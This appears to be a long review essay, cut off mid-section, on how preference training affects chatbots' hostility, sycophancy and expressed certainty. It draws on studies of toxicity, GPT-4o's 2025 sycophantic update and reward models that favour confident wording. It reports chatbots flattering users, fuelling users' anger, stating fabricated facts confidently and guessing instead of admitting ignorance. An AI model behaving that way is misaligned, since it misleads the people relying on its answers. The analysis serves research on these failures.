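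Improving the reward model's vote predictions did not improve the chatbots' behaviour either. When Scott and Roberts also gave the reward model each comment's community and posting time, its predictions improved by 3–4%. But after Falcon 1B was trained on chat prompts with this version, its toxicity score rose from 0.058 to 0.100. They attribute this to the reward model learning shortcuts about particular communities instead of general lessons about conversation. For Pythia 1B, the only other model tested this way, they report a negative toxicity score, which is hard to interpret.

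The paper's summary conflicts with its own results on truthfulness. Scott and Roberts write that KARMA reduced factuality in every condition, even when the model was given no Reddit text, and conclude that the problem lies in the votes. Truthfulness did fall in all six models after training on chat prompts. After training on Reddit threads, it fell in the two Falcon models and LLaMA but improved in all three Pythia models. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell in all twelve cases, but never by more than 0.03.

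The truthfulness scores are also puzzling. Pythia 70M, by far the smallest model, had the best score before training, yet it got only 20% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The negative numbers look like log probabilities, which can change with an answer's length and wording as well as its truth. Two models of very different sizes had nearly identical scores of −5.4, which may mean that training damaged both. Neither the general decline that Scott and Roberts describe nor the Pythia improvement is reliable evidence of how Reddit's votes affect accuracy.

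KARMA lists calibration as untested, and it did not score how certain the replies sounded. Its results therefore can't show whether training on Reddit votes made a model more confident, less confident or neither.

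## Whether human feedback makes chatbots less hostile

In an early test of whether RLHF lowers hostility, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 and InstructGPT continue unfinished sentences from Real Toxicity Prompts, then scored the continuations with Perspective API. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3 when an added instruction asked for safe and respectful text, but had no such advantage without it. Human raters found the same pattern in continuations of 1,729 prompts.

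InstructGPT had become better at obeying requests to be polite or toxic, but it wasn't more polite by default. The absolute rates in this test mean little, because the researchers chose a larger share of highly toxic openings than the standard test uses. Unlike InstructGPT, later chat models write less toxic text than their base models even when they aren't asked to be respectful.

### Base models and their chat versions

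In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) ran a similar test on base and chat versions of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, again with Perspective API. They used one set of prompts meant to elicit toxic text and one set of non-toxic prompts, and they don't mention telling the models to be respectful. The table gives what they call the toxicity probability.

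| Model | Toxic prompts: base | Toxic prompts: chat | Non-toxic prompts: base | Non-toxic prompts: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 62.79% | 20.33% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 79.26% | 21.67% | 4.67% |

On the non-toxic prompts, which are closer to what most users write, the chat versions' figures were lower than the base models' by about four-fifths or more. On the toxic prompts, the base models nearly always mirrored the tone. The chat versions mirrored it much less often, but their figures are still well over half. Based on the reweighting formula, we expect a large remainder like this wherever almost all of a model's replies were hostile before training on human feedback.

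These percentages are probably not average toxicity scores, although Zhang and colleagues describe them that way. The base Llama model's expected maximum score on the toxic prompts was 0.84, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. In other work with such prompts, "toxicity probability" means the share of prompts for which at least one of several continuations is toxic. If the table shows that, the rates for single replies are much lower. With ten independent continuations per prompt, for example, 98.75% would mean that about 35% of replies were toxic, and 62.79% would mean about 9%. The chat version would still be clearly better, and by a larger ratio.

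The prompts are also fragments of somebody else's text, such as "People think we are idiots who tell fart jokes", so a model that continues in the same tone isn't insulting its user. A chat model can also get a low score by declining to continue. One continuation in the study did both, completing an insult with an obscenity and then adding, "I can't engage with that kind of language."

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) came closer to real online discussion. They had nine open models imitate particular users in one-sentence replies to messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit's main politics forum, then trained a classifier to tell the machine replies from human ones. The four base models generally fooled the classifier more often than the chat models did. Even with the most effective prompts, the classifier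 was right about 75–85% of the time on the base models' replies, compared with 50% for guessing. The study used no human judges, so it doesn't show that people would find the base models more convincing.

To find out which features distinguished the models' replies from human ones, Pagan and colleagues trained a second type of classifier on measurable features such as word length, hashtags, emoji and a toxicity score. The toxicity score was among the most useful features for nearly all the models on all three sites. This doesn't establish that the models were too polite to pass as social media users, because a feature's importance doesn't show whether the human or machine replies scored higher, and the paper never reports which did. The direction could even differ between models, because each was analysed separately. Other evidence makes it likely that the chat models were more polite than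 the human users, but we can't tell for the base models.

When the researchers added examples of a user's past replies and other context to the prompt, the models became harder for the classifier to detect. Hashtags and emoji then mattered less on X, while the toxicity score became relatively more important on X and Reddit. The difference in toxicity, whatever its direction, seems harder to remove by prompting than differences in formatting. A model could also fool the classifier without matching people's emotional tone. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was among the hardest to detect, but its use of topical and emotional words was among the least like people's.

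### Chatbots and people answering the same posts

If chatbots had simply inherited the tone of forums, their answers to forum posts should sound about as quarrelsome as people's answers. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, collected open-ended questions from 175 Reddit communities and had six chat models answer a subset of them, instructing the models to "behave like several social media users". A classifier trained on Reddit discussions then estimated how likely each comment was to show high agreeableness, the personality trait of being cooperative and considerate.

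Human comments averaged 0.309, with a standard deviation of 0.066. The models ranged from 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4, slightly above the human average, to 0.42 for Llama 3.3 70B, well above it. Claude could also swear in a friendly way. When a user complained of memory loss, it replied "Holy shit, yes!" and claimed to have the same trouble.

This comparison has two opposing biases. The researchers kept only human comments of 100 to 300 words, which excludes one-line jibes, so the average Reddit comment is probably less agreeable than their figure suggests. But many of the questions were about subjects like homeschooling or bodybuilding, where even Reddit users have little reason to argue. The researchers also told the models to imitate social media users, so the study doesn't measure the models' default tone. It does show that these models were still somewhat more agreeable than Reddit users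 in that role.

A harder test is how chatbots reply to somebody who is already being offensive. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2025) collected 853 offensive Twitter comments about news articles, each with a reply from another person. Nearly all the replies were counterspeech, meaning they challenged or condemned the comment. The researchers also asked language models to write counterspeech to the same comments. Annotators sorted the human and GPT-4 replies by strategy.

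| Strategy | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile language | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8% | 8.6% |
| Questioning the comment | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Positive tone | 12.9% | 20.2% |
| Presenting facts | 10.0% | 13.7% |

GPT-4 used less sarcasm, fewer challenging questions and less open abuse than the human writers, so the difference includes combative forms that a toxicity classifier may miss. The labels are rough, with an agreement statistic of only 0.35 between annotators, but a separate toxicity classifier also scored GPT-4's replies lower, at an average of 0.039 compared with 0.13 for the human replies. When the researchers showed GPT-4 five human examples and told it which strategy to use, with hostile language among the strategies, its average rose to 0.058, still less than half the human figure.

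GPT-4's replies typically appealed for respect and understanding, and were more than twice as long as the human ones. When evaluators imagined that they had written the offensive comment, 77.4% said the model's reply would convince them more easily. People who had actually written it might be harder to convince.

The third comparison comes from r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where people recommend stocks and ridicule each other's picks. Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, took 15,206 posts that argued for or against a stock and compared the human replies with replies by the chat version of Mistral 7B. They measured how bullish each reply was, meaning how strongly it suggested that the price would rise. A language model read the post and gave the probability of a rise, then read the post and the reply together and gave it again:

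effect of a reply = P(rise | post and reply) − P(rise | post alone)

The posts alone averaged 0.63 for bullishness. Adding a human reply lowered this to 0.40, while adding the chatbot's reply raised it to 0.66. But the chat model that wrote the replies also judged them. When the base version of Mistral 7B was the judge, the gap between chatbot and people shrank from about 0.26 to 0.11. With the base model as judge, its own replies were only 0.02 more bullish than people's. The chat model's replies were more bullish than the base model's under either judge.

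The chatbot was more bullish than people even about stocks that the user expected to fall. If it had merely agreed with users more than people do, it would have been gloomier about those stocks, so it seems to have had a general tendency to be positive. This doesn't show that it was less hostile, because an abusive reply can still recommend a company's shares, and nobody scored these replies for insults. The study is evidence that post-training can change a model's outlook as well as its manners. A user who wants a frank opinion of an investment may be better off asking people, who were less positive.

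### Separating human feedback from other training

None of these newer comparisons shows what human feedback contributed. Some, like the agreeableness and counterspeech studies, compare chat models with people but include no base model, so they can't show which stage of training made the difference. Others compare a base model with its chat version, which narrows the cause down to post-training, but post-training includes training on example answers as well as any preference training. The format also changes, because the chat model receives the text as a message from a user and the base model receives it as a document to continue. Balasubramaniam and colleagues say they can't separate these causes.

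The chat version of Mistral 7B may have been trained without human preferences. Mistral AI's 2023 paper describes fine-tuning it on public instruction data and doesn't mention preference training. So a base model can plausibly lose some of its hostility, and gain some cheerfulness, from example answers alone.

The InstructGPT comparison is cleaner because OpenAI also tested a version trained only on example answers. In the toxicity test, that version was less toxic than both GPT-3 and the version that then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Without an instruction to be respectful, the RLHF version was about as toxic as GPT-3. Taken at face value, this means that training on example answers reduced hostility and RLHF reversed the improvement.

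The least toxic model may have scored well simply because it wrote so little. The raters also found that its continuations followed on least well from the prompts, and they liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote something very short or broken, which would have left little room for offensive content. Either way, the result doesn't support the idea that RLHF made InstructGPT civil. It applies to one model from 2022, though, and developers have since put far more effort into training against abuse.

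In their 4chan experiments, Li and colleagues also isolated the effect of preference training by applying DPO directly to base models. DPO lowered toxicity much more in the model trained on some 4chan text than in the one trained on none. KARMA's tests of reinforcement learning on Reddit votes gave mixed results. So preference training can reduce hostility by itself, but it doesn't always, and the size of the effect depends on the preferences and on what the model had learned before.

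Another approach is to look for tone in the preference data themselves. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human-like a text sounds by asking whether it reads more like something a person said or something a thing said. They used the old base model GPT-2 to calculate:

HumT = log [ P("He said" or "She said", then the text) ÷ P("It said", then the text) ]

A greeting such as "Hello!" gets a positive score because GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said", while computer code gets a negative score. The researchers scored the answers in five preference datasets, including the Stanford collection of Reddit comments. In all five, the preferred answers were on average slightly less human-like than the rejected ones. The largest difference was about 4%, in PRISM, a dataset with many questions about contested values. Among greetings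 in PRISM, the preferred ones were about 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

On the same kind of measure, the preferred answers were also slightly less warm and more socially distant. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that raters make chatbots nice by rewarding friendliness. When people later compared answers for the researchers, some liked "friendly" ones, but others found them "too friendly" or disliked an AI that pretended to care. They also liked answers that got to the point.

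Cheng and colleagues then tested how such preferences change a model. They used DPO to train the chat version of Llama 3 8B on 500 preference pairs, chosen at random without regard to how human-like the answers were. The model's text still became less human-like. This isolates the effect of a small amount of extra preference training, though the model had already had a good deal of post-training.

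People in forum quarrels write in their own voices and use "I" and "you" a lot, so a preference for impersonal answers should push a chatbot away from that style. But this is an inference about style, not a finding about hostility, and an impersonal answer can still be contemptuous ("Competent readers will notice the error"). Cheng and colleagues also point out that chatbots rarely write anything cold or antisocial, so in most of these pairs the raters were probably choosing between friendly and neutral answers. A weak preference for the neutral one is little evidence of how they would judge an insult.

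### From agreeable to flattering

Training a chatbot to be less hostile can go too far and make it flatter users. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had meant the update to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

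In its second and longer account, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model had tried to please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and reinforcing negative emotions. Fueling a user's anger can involve hostility towards someone else. In an invented example, a user writes that his sister is an idiot for doubting that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot answers, "You have every right to be furious. She clearly doesn't respect your intelligence." The reply is warm towards the user and hostile towards his sister, so a test that looks only for insults to the user would miss the hostility. DialoGPT and GPT-3 also tended to side with offensive commenters on Reddit, but OpenAI attributed its model's behaviour to training signals, not forum text.

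The first account mentions the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons only as one of the signals OpenAI used to teach its models in general, whereas the second describes them as a new signal in this update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's defence that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That is reasonable, but a response can get a thumbs-up and still have something wrong with it.

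Because the update included other changes, OpenAI's account can't show how much of the flattery came from the buttons. It is still good evidence that user feedback can be part of the problem, since the company had full access to its own training and little reason to invent this explanation. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testers were told to focus on tone and style but were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and favourable user trials outweighed the unease some testers reported.

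The thumbs-up data and HumT can both be right, even though the first seems to show feedback favouring gushing and the second seems to show it favouring less warmth. HumT measures whether a text sounds like a person speaking, not whether it agrees with anyone. A chatbot can therefore flatter someone in an impersonal tone, for example by writing "The plan is sound and the reasoning is excellent" about a bad plan.

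People can also recognise sycophancy in a reply and still prefer it. In a small check for *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), three of the researchers compared GPT-4o's advice with highly rated Reddit comments on 20 posts from a self-discipline forum. They rated GPT-4o as more supportive, respectful and sycophantic than the top comments, but usually ranked its advice first. It averaged 2.72 on a scale where 3 is best, against 1.88 for the top comment. The three raters had designed the study and do not represent the public, but if ordinary users judge in the same way, they will reward some flattery along with the respect when they vote.

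A reply can be respectful without agreeing, however. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested this on posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. The researchers had a language model rewrite replies to sound more receptive to the asker, and for the human comments they checked whether the rewriting had changed the conclusion. When the verdict was that the asker was in the wrong, participants preferred the new version by an average of 1.17 points for human comments but only 0.28 for models' replies, most likely because the models' replies were already fairly receptive. People evidently didn't need a more favourable verdict to prefer a reply, so a developer could reward courteous delivery of bad news without rewarding agreement.

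## Whether human feedback makes chatbots sound more certain

People who rate a chatbot's answers see how certain and how polite each one sounds, so their choices may change both traits. Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing models from 2023 at different stages of training. They found that RLHF reversed the balance between words expressing doubt and words expressing certainty.

### The reversal in models of 2023

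The researchers used 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 49 differently worded prompts, 40 of which asked the model to show how certain it was. They then searched the answers for 76 strengtheners, such as "undoubtedly", and 105 weakeners, such as "it could be".

In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers both used more phrases expressing uncertainty than certainty, while the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did the opposite. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal from base to chat versions. But the Llama chat models were trained on both example answers and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison is evidence that RLHF in particular causes the reversal, and it covers just one model per stage.

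Six of the nine finished models that Zhou and colleagues tested used more strengtheners than weakeners, Claude 2 was more balanced, and two smaller models (Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant) used more weakeners. Across all nine, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but a user who trusted every strengthener, such as "I'm confident", would have been wrong nearly half the time.

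Most of the prompts asked for a marker, so these counts mainly show which kind a model uses when asked for one. Without such a request, the same models nearly always gave plain statements.

### Why a penalty on doubt leads to flat assertion

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with phrases expressing certainty scored 0.82, and replies with phrases expressing uncertainty scored −1.86.

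The reweighting formula for RLHF shows how such scores would change a chat model. The starting shares below are invented, and β is 1.

| Wording | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 80% | 99.6% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 8% | 0.4% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 12% | 0.04% |

After training, strengtheners are about a twentieth as common. Weakeners were more common than strengtheners before training, but strengtheners now outnumber them by nearly ten to one. Based on these scores, we would therefore expect a chatbot to say "It's Nouakchott" far more often than "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott".

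The reward scores also explain part of the rise in strengtheners. When a prompt requires a marker, a model that follows the instruction must use either a strengthener or a hedge, and the reward gap multiplies the odds of a strengthener by about 14. But the scores don't favor adding "undoubtedly" over simply stating the answer. OpenAI and Meta trained their models with their own reward models, which may have scored these phrases differently.

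Zhou and colleagues then looked at the preference datasets behind the OpenAssistant model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons of pairs, raters were biased against doubt, choosing texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. But they also slightly preferred plain texts to strengthened ones.

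The reward model's average scores imply a much stronger preference for plain statements than people showed in the data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores would mean that people choose a plain statement over a hedged one 99.7% of the time. The reward model may have exaggerated a mild preference, or it may be unreliable on such short replies.

Human raters may prefer unhedged answers partly because hedged ones are wrong more often. That was the case in the MMLU test, and if the same is true in the preference data, a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject more hedged answers. The reward model test is better evidence of a bias against the wording itself, because the researchers varied the phrase while asking the same kind of question.

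### How readers treat a plain statement

To test how readers respond when a chatbot drops its hedges without adding boasts, Zhou and colleagues had 25 Americans play a trivia game about little-known capitals with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on that answer or look it up.

Readers relied on answers that expressed certainty 89% of the time, on plain statements 86% of the time, and on hedged answers just under 10% of the time. They relied on "Undoubtedly it's" 84% of the time, no more often than on a plain statement, and on "I think it's" 44% of the time. So when training removes a hedge, it has nearly the same effect on readers as adding an expression of certainty.

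In another version of the game, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether Marvin had been right. During the first 20 rounds, Marvin gave one group five confident wrong answers and another group five hedged right answers. Marvin's wording was reliable for both groups in the last 30 rounds, but the first group made good decisions in only 86% of those rounds, compared with 98% for the second. A few confident mistakes apparently harmed later decisions more than a few needless hedges did, though the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

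### Mistakes that assertive wording hides

Raters can penalise a mistake only if they notice it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether assertive wording makes mistakes harder to notice. They told five chat models to answer cautiously, authoritatively or in their ordinary style, and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers themselves checked a sample.

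| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers judged the authoritative answers wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported errors more often in the cautious answers. Their error rate was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers but less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones, even though their instructions were to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which helps to explain their lower error rate in the researchers' count. The researchers checked at most about 60 answers per style and knew what they were testing, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

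A reward model trained on crowdworkers' choices may therefore learn to score confident false answers as good ones. Separate groups of raters also scored each answer for quality and for how "assertive and persuasive" it was, and the two scores correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher marks, since good answers are usually more persuasive. The cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings, while the authoritative ones scored only slightly above the ordinary ones. That fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that people penalize doubt more than they reward certainty.

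Hosking and colleagues have weaker evidence on what RLHF does with these preferences. Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. But the two companies used different base models, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. Perhaps more usefully, they found that Command's answers earned good ratings while sounding comparatively unassertive.

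### Rewarding a high number

Researchers can ask a model for a numerical confidence rating instead of interpreting its phrases. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. The models' ratings covered much of the scale before preference training but were mostly high afterwards.

The researchers suspected that reward models favored confidence, so they added a random confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one of two identical answers and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, even when the original raters had rejected the answer, so the difference in scores had nothing to do with quality.

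Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they retrained the reward model on such pairs, so that it preferred high confidence on answers raters had chosen and low confidence on answers raters had rejected. In the second, they left the reward model alone and changed the calculation:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if the stated confidence is 90% and 1.4 if it is 10%. An answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for answers that score above average.

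The table shows Llama 3 8B's calibration error when it answered without written reasoning, with the share of right answers in brackets.

| Test | Example answers only | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 0.093 (87%) | 0.068 (91%) | 0.027 (90%) | 0.032 (91%) |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.208 (72%) | 0.173 (76%) | 0.121 (77%) | 0.046 (77%) |
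| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.461 (41%) | 0.425 (47%) | 0.399 (47%) | 0.349 (45%) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.861 (12%) | 0.884 (11%) | 0.839 (12%) | 0.803 (10%) |

Both corrections reduced the error on every test here with little or no loss of accuracy, and the model's scores on general conversation stayed about the same. On the mathematics problems, however, the corrected models' stated confidence was still far too high, because nearly all their answers were wrong.

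Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but most of their results for Llama contradict this. Llama's calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six tests, each with and without written reasoning. For Mistral 7B, the changes were small, with error rising in some comparisons and falling in others. RLHF can raise a model's stated confidence and still improve its calibration if accuracy improves enough, which may be what happened to Llama.

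The corrections also did little to help users tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 if the ratings were random. On the common-sense test, AUC was 0.58 after both ordinary RLHF and the adjusted reward, although the adjusted reward reduced the calibration error by almost three-quarters. The correction seems mainly to have lowered the model's average confidence to match its average accuracy.

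Another weakness is that both corrections use raters' preferences to decide which answers deserve confidence. If crowdworkers miss most of the errors in authoritative answers, as they did in Hosking and colleagues' study, the corrected reward will sometimes increase when a chatbot states a falsehood confidently.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI measured the model's internal confidence on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probability it gave to each of the options A to D with how often that option was right. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts.

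Training on next-word prediction tends to make a model calibrated. If a base model gave 90% to options that were right 70% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, so training pushes them down. Reinforcement learning instead optimises for reward, which can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a base model correctly gives option A 70% and option B 30%. If the reward model scores A one point higher and β is 1, the reweighting formula raises A to 86%. The model is then overconfident by 16 percentage points, because it has learned nothing new about the question.

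This comparison concerns the probabilities behind an answer, which users never see, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 began to sound more certain. One remedy for overconfident probabilities is to raise the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely words more often. Zhou and colleagues found that the preference for strengtheners remained even at the highest temperature. Developers who correct a model's probabilities may therefore still have to change its wording.

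### The "polite liar"

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) generalizes from findings like these to argue that RLHF leads chatbots to state falsehoods with confidence. Raters like full, fluent and helpful answers and mark down "I don't know", so chatbots learn to make assertions whether or not they have grounds for them. DeVilling compares the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In this account, a chatbot can produce bullshit without any intention to deceive, because its reward depends on the impression it makes.

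The most persuasive part of DeVilling's essay is the distinction between calibration and humility. If a model is internally 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But if it writes "The answer is X" every time, its readers get 15 false answers with no warning. The reader experiment supports this point, since people treated plain statements almost exactly like declarations of certainty.

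Truth has some influence on the reward, though DeVilling claims it has none. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered an answer's quality rating, though by much less than a refusal did. On most of the factual questions in Shapira and colleagues' study of sycophancy, reward models gave higher average scores to replies that corrected the user than to replies that agreed. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF reduces some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can catch errors such as the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

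DeVilling describes the paper as conceptual and offers its examples as illustrations. In one, a commercial model from October 2024 gives the exact time in Tokyo. It doesn't admit that it has no access to a clock until the user objects. This is certainly confident fabrication, but the exchange can't show that raters caused it.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. They compare a chatbot to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than a blank, so the student should always guess.

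The researchers examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. A developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each question, how confident it must be before answering. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. The average score for an attempt is then:

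p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses nine, so a model that is 80% sure would lose an average of one point by answering and should decline. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding this rule to the existing popular tests, because a few special tests for fabrication can't outweigh dozens that reward it.

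They also show that many falsehoods begin before any rater or test is involved. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer ones missing from its training text. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in that text is a good estimate of how often the model will encounter one that doesn't appear there at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of them wrong, even if every statement in the training text is true. DeVilling's argument can therefore explain at most why post-training fails to remove such falsehoods or makes them sound more certain.

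### Comparing the two explanations

The two explanations lead to different predictions about wording. An exam that marks only the final answer gives the same point to "Nouakchott" and to "I'm not sure, but maybe Nouakchott", so it rewards guessing but not dropping the hedge. Kalai and colleagues accept this limit and say their paper is about the choice of what to say. Raters, however, see the whole sentence, so their dislike of doubt can explain why the hedge disappears. In the GPT-3 comparison, the wording changed at the stage where raters' preferences were introduced.

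The exam explanation better accounts for guesses that no rater would have rewarded for style. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew and to give just the day and month. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A bare date contains no fluent or reassuring prose, so it is hard to attribute these guesses to raters' preference for polished writing. They could still reflect raters' dislike of refusals.

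Neither paper tests its explanation by training a model. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train copies of one base model, one on raters' preferences, one on right-or-wrong marks, and one on marks that penalise mistakes, then measure how often each copy guesses and how certain it sounds. Until then, the best reading is that tests encourage models to answer when they don't know, and raters encourage them to leave out their doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the causes this way, though it says raters often prefer confident answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found mainly an aversion to hedged ones.

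### Training and wording since 2025

Results from 2023 don't show that every newer chatbot sounds too sure. In a 2026 study by Gani and colleagues, a Qwen model trained further on written-out reasoning sounded much less decisive than the ordinary chat version, and Claude Opus 4.8 drew notice that year for its caveats. But newer models still have trouble choosing meaningful hedges.

In Liu and Cohan's tests, models' internal confidence typically ranged from 0 to 1, but the average confidence behind each hedge fell within the same narrow band. The larger models had several distinguishable levels within that band. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used each hedge at a fairly steady level of confidence, with an average error of 0.08 on the same kind of task and 0.12 on other kinds. But its ranking of hedges from least to most confident correlated at only 0.32 between tasks. Rewarding models just for hedging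 more would therefore make their prose more cautious without telling the reader much about which answers to doubt.

Developers can reward a model more directly for stating its confidence accurately. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question. If it claims 90% confidence, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. If it claims 60%, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Claiming either more or less than 60% would increase the average penalty.

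A reward of this kind doesn't depend on whether a rater likes the sound of certainty, but it needs questions with checkable answers. It also trains only the number, not the prose around it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may eventually learn to match their words to their confidence, and cite *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), on training models to reason about their uncertainty. They add that stating exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

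### How often current models guess

The latest models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of those it couldn't answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The other three rates come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

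| Model | Share of unknown answers it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all trained chatbots on human preferences, so human feedback alone doesn't determine whether the rate is 59% or 4%. The gap probably reflects other training choices, including how heavily each company penalises a wrong answer compared with no answer.

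A low rate doesn't make a model better for every purpose, because the rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. In an invented example, two models take a test of 1,000 questions. The first answers 700 correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 300, making 177 mistakes. The second answers 400 correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the other 600, making 66 mistakes. If each mistake loses one point, the first model does better, with 523 points to 334. If each mistake loses nine points, as under Kalai and colleagues' 90% threshold, the second does better, with −194 points to −893.

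A guess stated plainly looks just like knowledge, so a model that usually answers without hedging will mislead people more often if it also guesses more often. But the rate doesn't measure wording, so a model could hedge every guess and still have a very high rate. Its users would probably check most of those guesses, since participants in Zhou and colleagues' game relied on answers with weakeners less than 10% of the time.

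## Whether combative speech remains available after tuning

Chat models seldom insult people who ask ordinary questions, but they may still be able to. Post-training might only suppress a combative tone that the model learned from the web. If so, the model should still have internal patterns for the tone, and a small push should bring it back. If post-training had erased the tone, the model would have to learn it again from new examples.

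The reweighting formula for RLHF suggests that tuning suppresses combative speech without removing it. In the ideal case, training makes hostile replies rarer but never impossible, which is why most replies were still hostile after training in the invented thread where 95% had started out that way. Real training departs from this ideal, so researchers have to test actual models to see what combative speech remains.

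### How sparse autoencoders find directions

As a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because it contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions:

activity ≈ fixed starting point + a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + …

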